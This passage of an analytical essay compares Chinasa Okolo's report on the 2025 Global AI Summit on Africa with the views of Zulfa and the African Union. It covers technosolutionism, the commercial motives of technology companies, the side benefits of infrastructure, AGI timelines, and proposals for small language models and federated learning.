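Chinasa Okolo, a researcher and former fellow of the Brookings Institution, had published a similar warning a few weeks before the Windhoek forum. *AI is not Africa's savior* (Okolo, 2025) reports on the first Global AI Summit on Africa, which the Rwandan government hosted in April 2025 for almost 2,000 delegates. The summit produced a declaration on AI that 49 of the African Union's 55 members signed. Okolo welcomed it as the first major international forum to represent African perspectives fully, but was troubled by the hype. At a session sponsored by Google and two other organisations, someone distributed a report claiming that AI was "the Only Way" to transform critical sectors in sub-Saharan Africa.

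Okolo calls this technosolutionism, which is much the same as Zulfa's techno-chauvinism, and offers a more specific explanation. Technology companies want to sell their products, and African governments are probably their largest potential customers on the continent. This commercial motive is easier to investigate than a narrative that nearly everyone shares, but it doesn't account for grassroots movements adopting the same language, which Zulfa at least tries to explain.

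They differ more over the likely benefits. Okolo thinks that even if the current AI boom collapses, investment in electricity, telecommunications and education could leave Africans with steadier power, better internet access and stronger schools. The disagreement is partly factual, but none of them offers figures that would settle it. Okolo and the African Union are right about the side benefits if a new power line for a data centre also supplies the surrounding villages, but Zulfa's point about unequal power looks stronger if the line supplies only the data centre.

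Okolo rejected a prediction at the summit that artificial general intelligence, a system as capable as people across a wide range of tasks, would arrive by the end of 2025, and wrote that AI was still quite far from it. That second judgment soon became outdated, given the progress METR has measured since, but Okolo's point that a system can't be called general if it fails in most of the world's languages still holds. Zulfa's argument depends much less on the limits of the technology, because the profits from a very capable system can still stay abroad.

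Okolo's priorities are closer to Zulfa's than to the African Union's. Okolo doesn't want AI to distract governments from basic needs, and wants African researchers and communities to direct the work on AI. But Okolo's practical proposals are about engineering, and include small language models that run on phones and federated learning, which trains a shared model without gathering everyone's data in one place. These would suit places with poor connections, and federated learning could reduce the extraction of data that Zulfa objects to. It would still leave open who owns the finished model and what African users pay for it.
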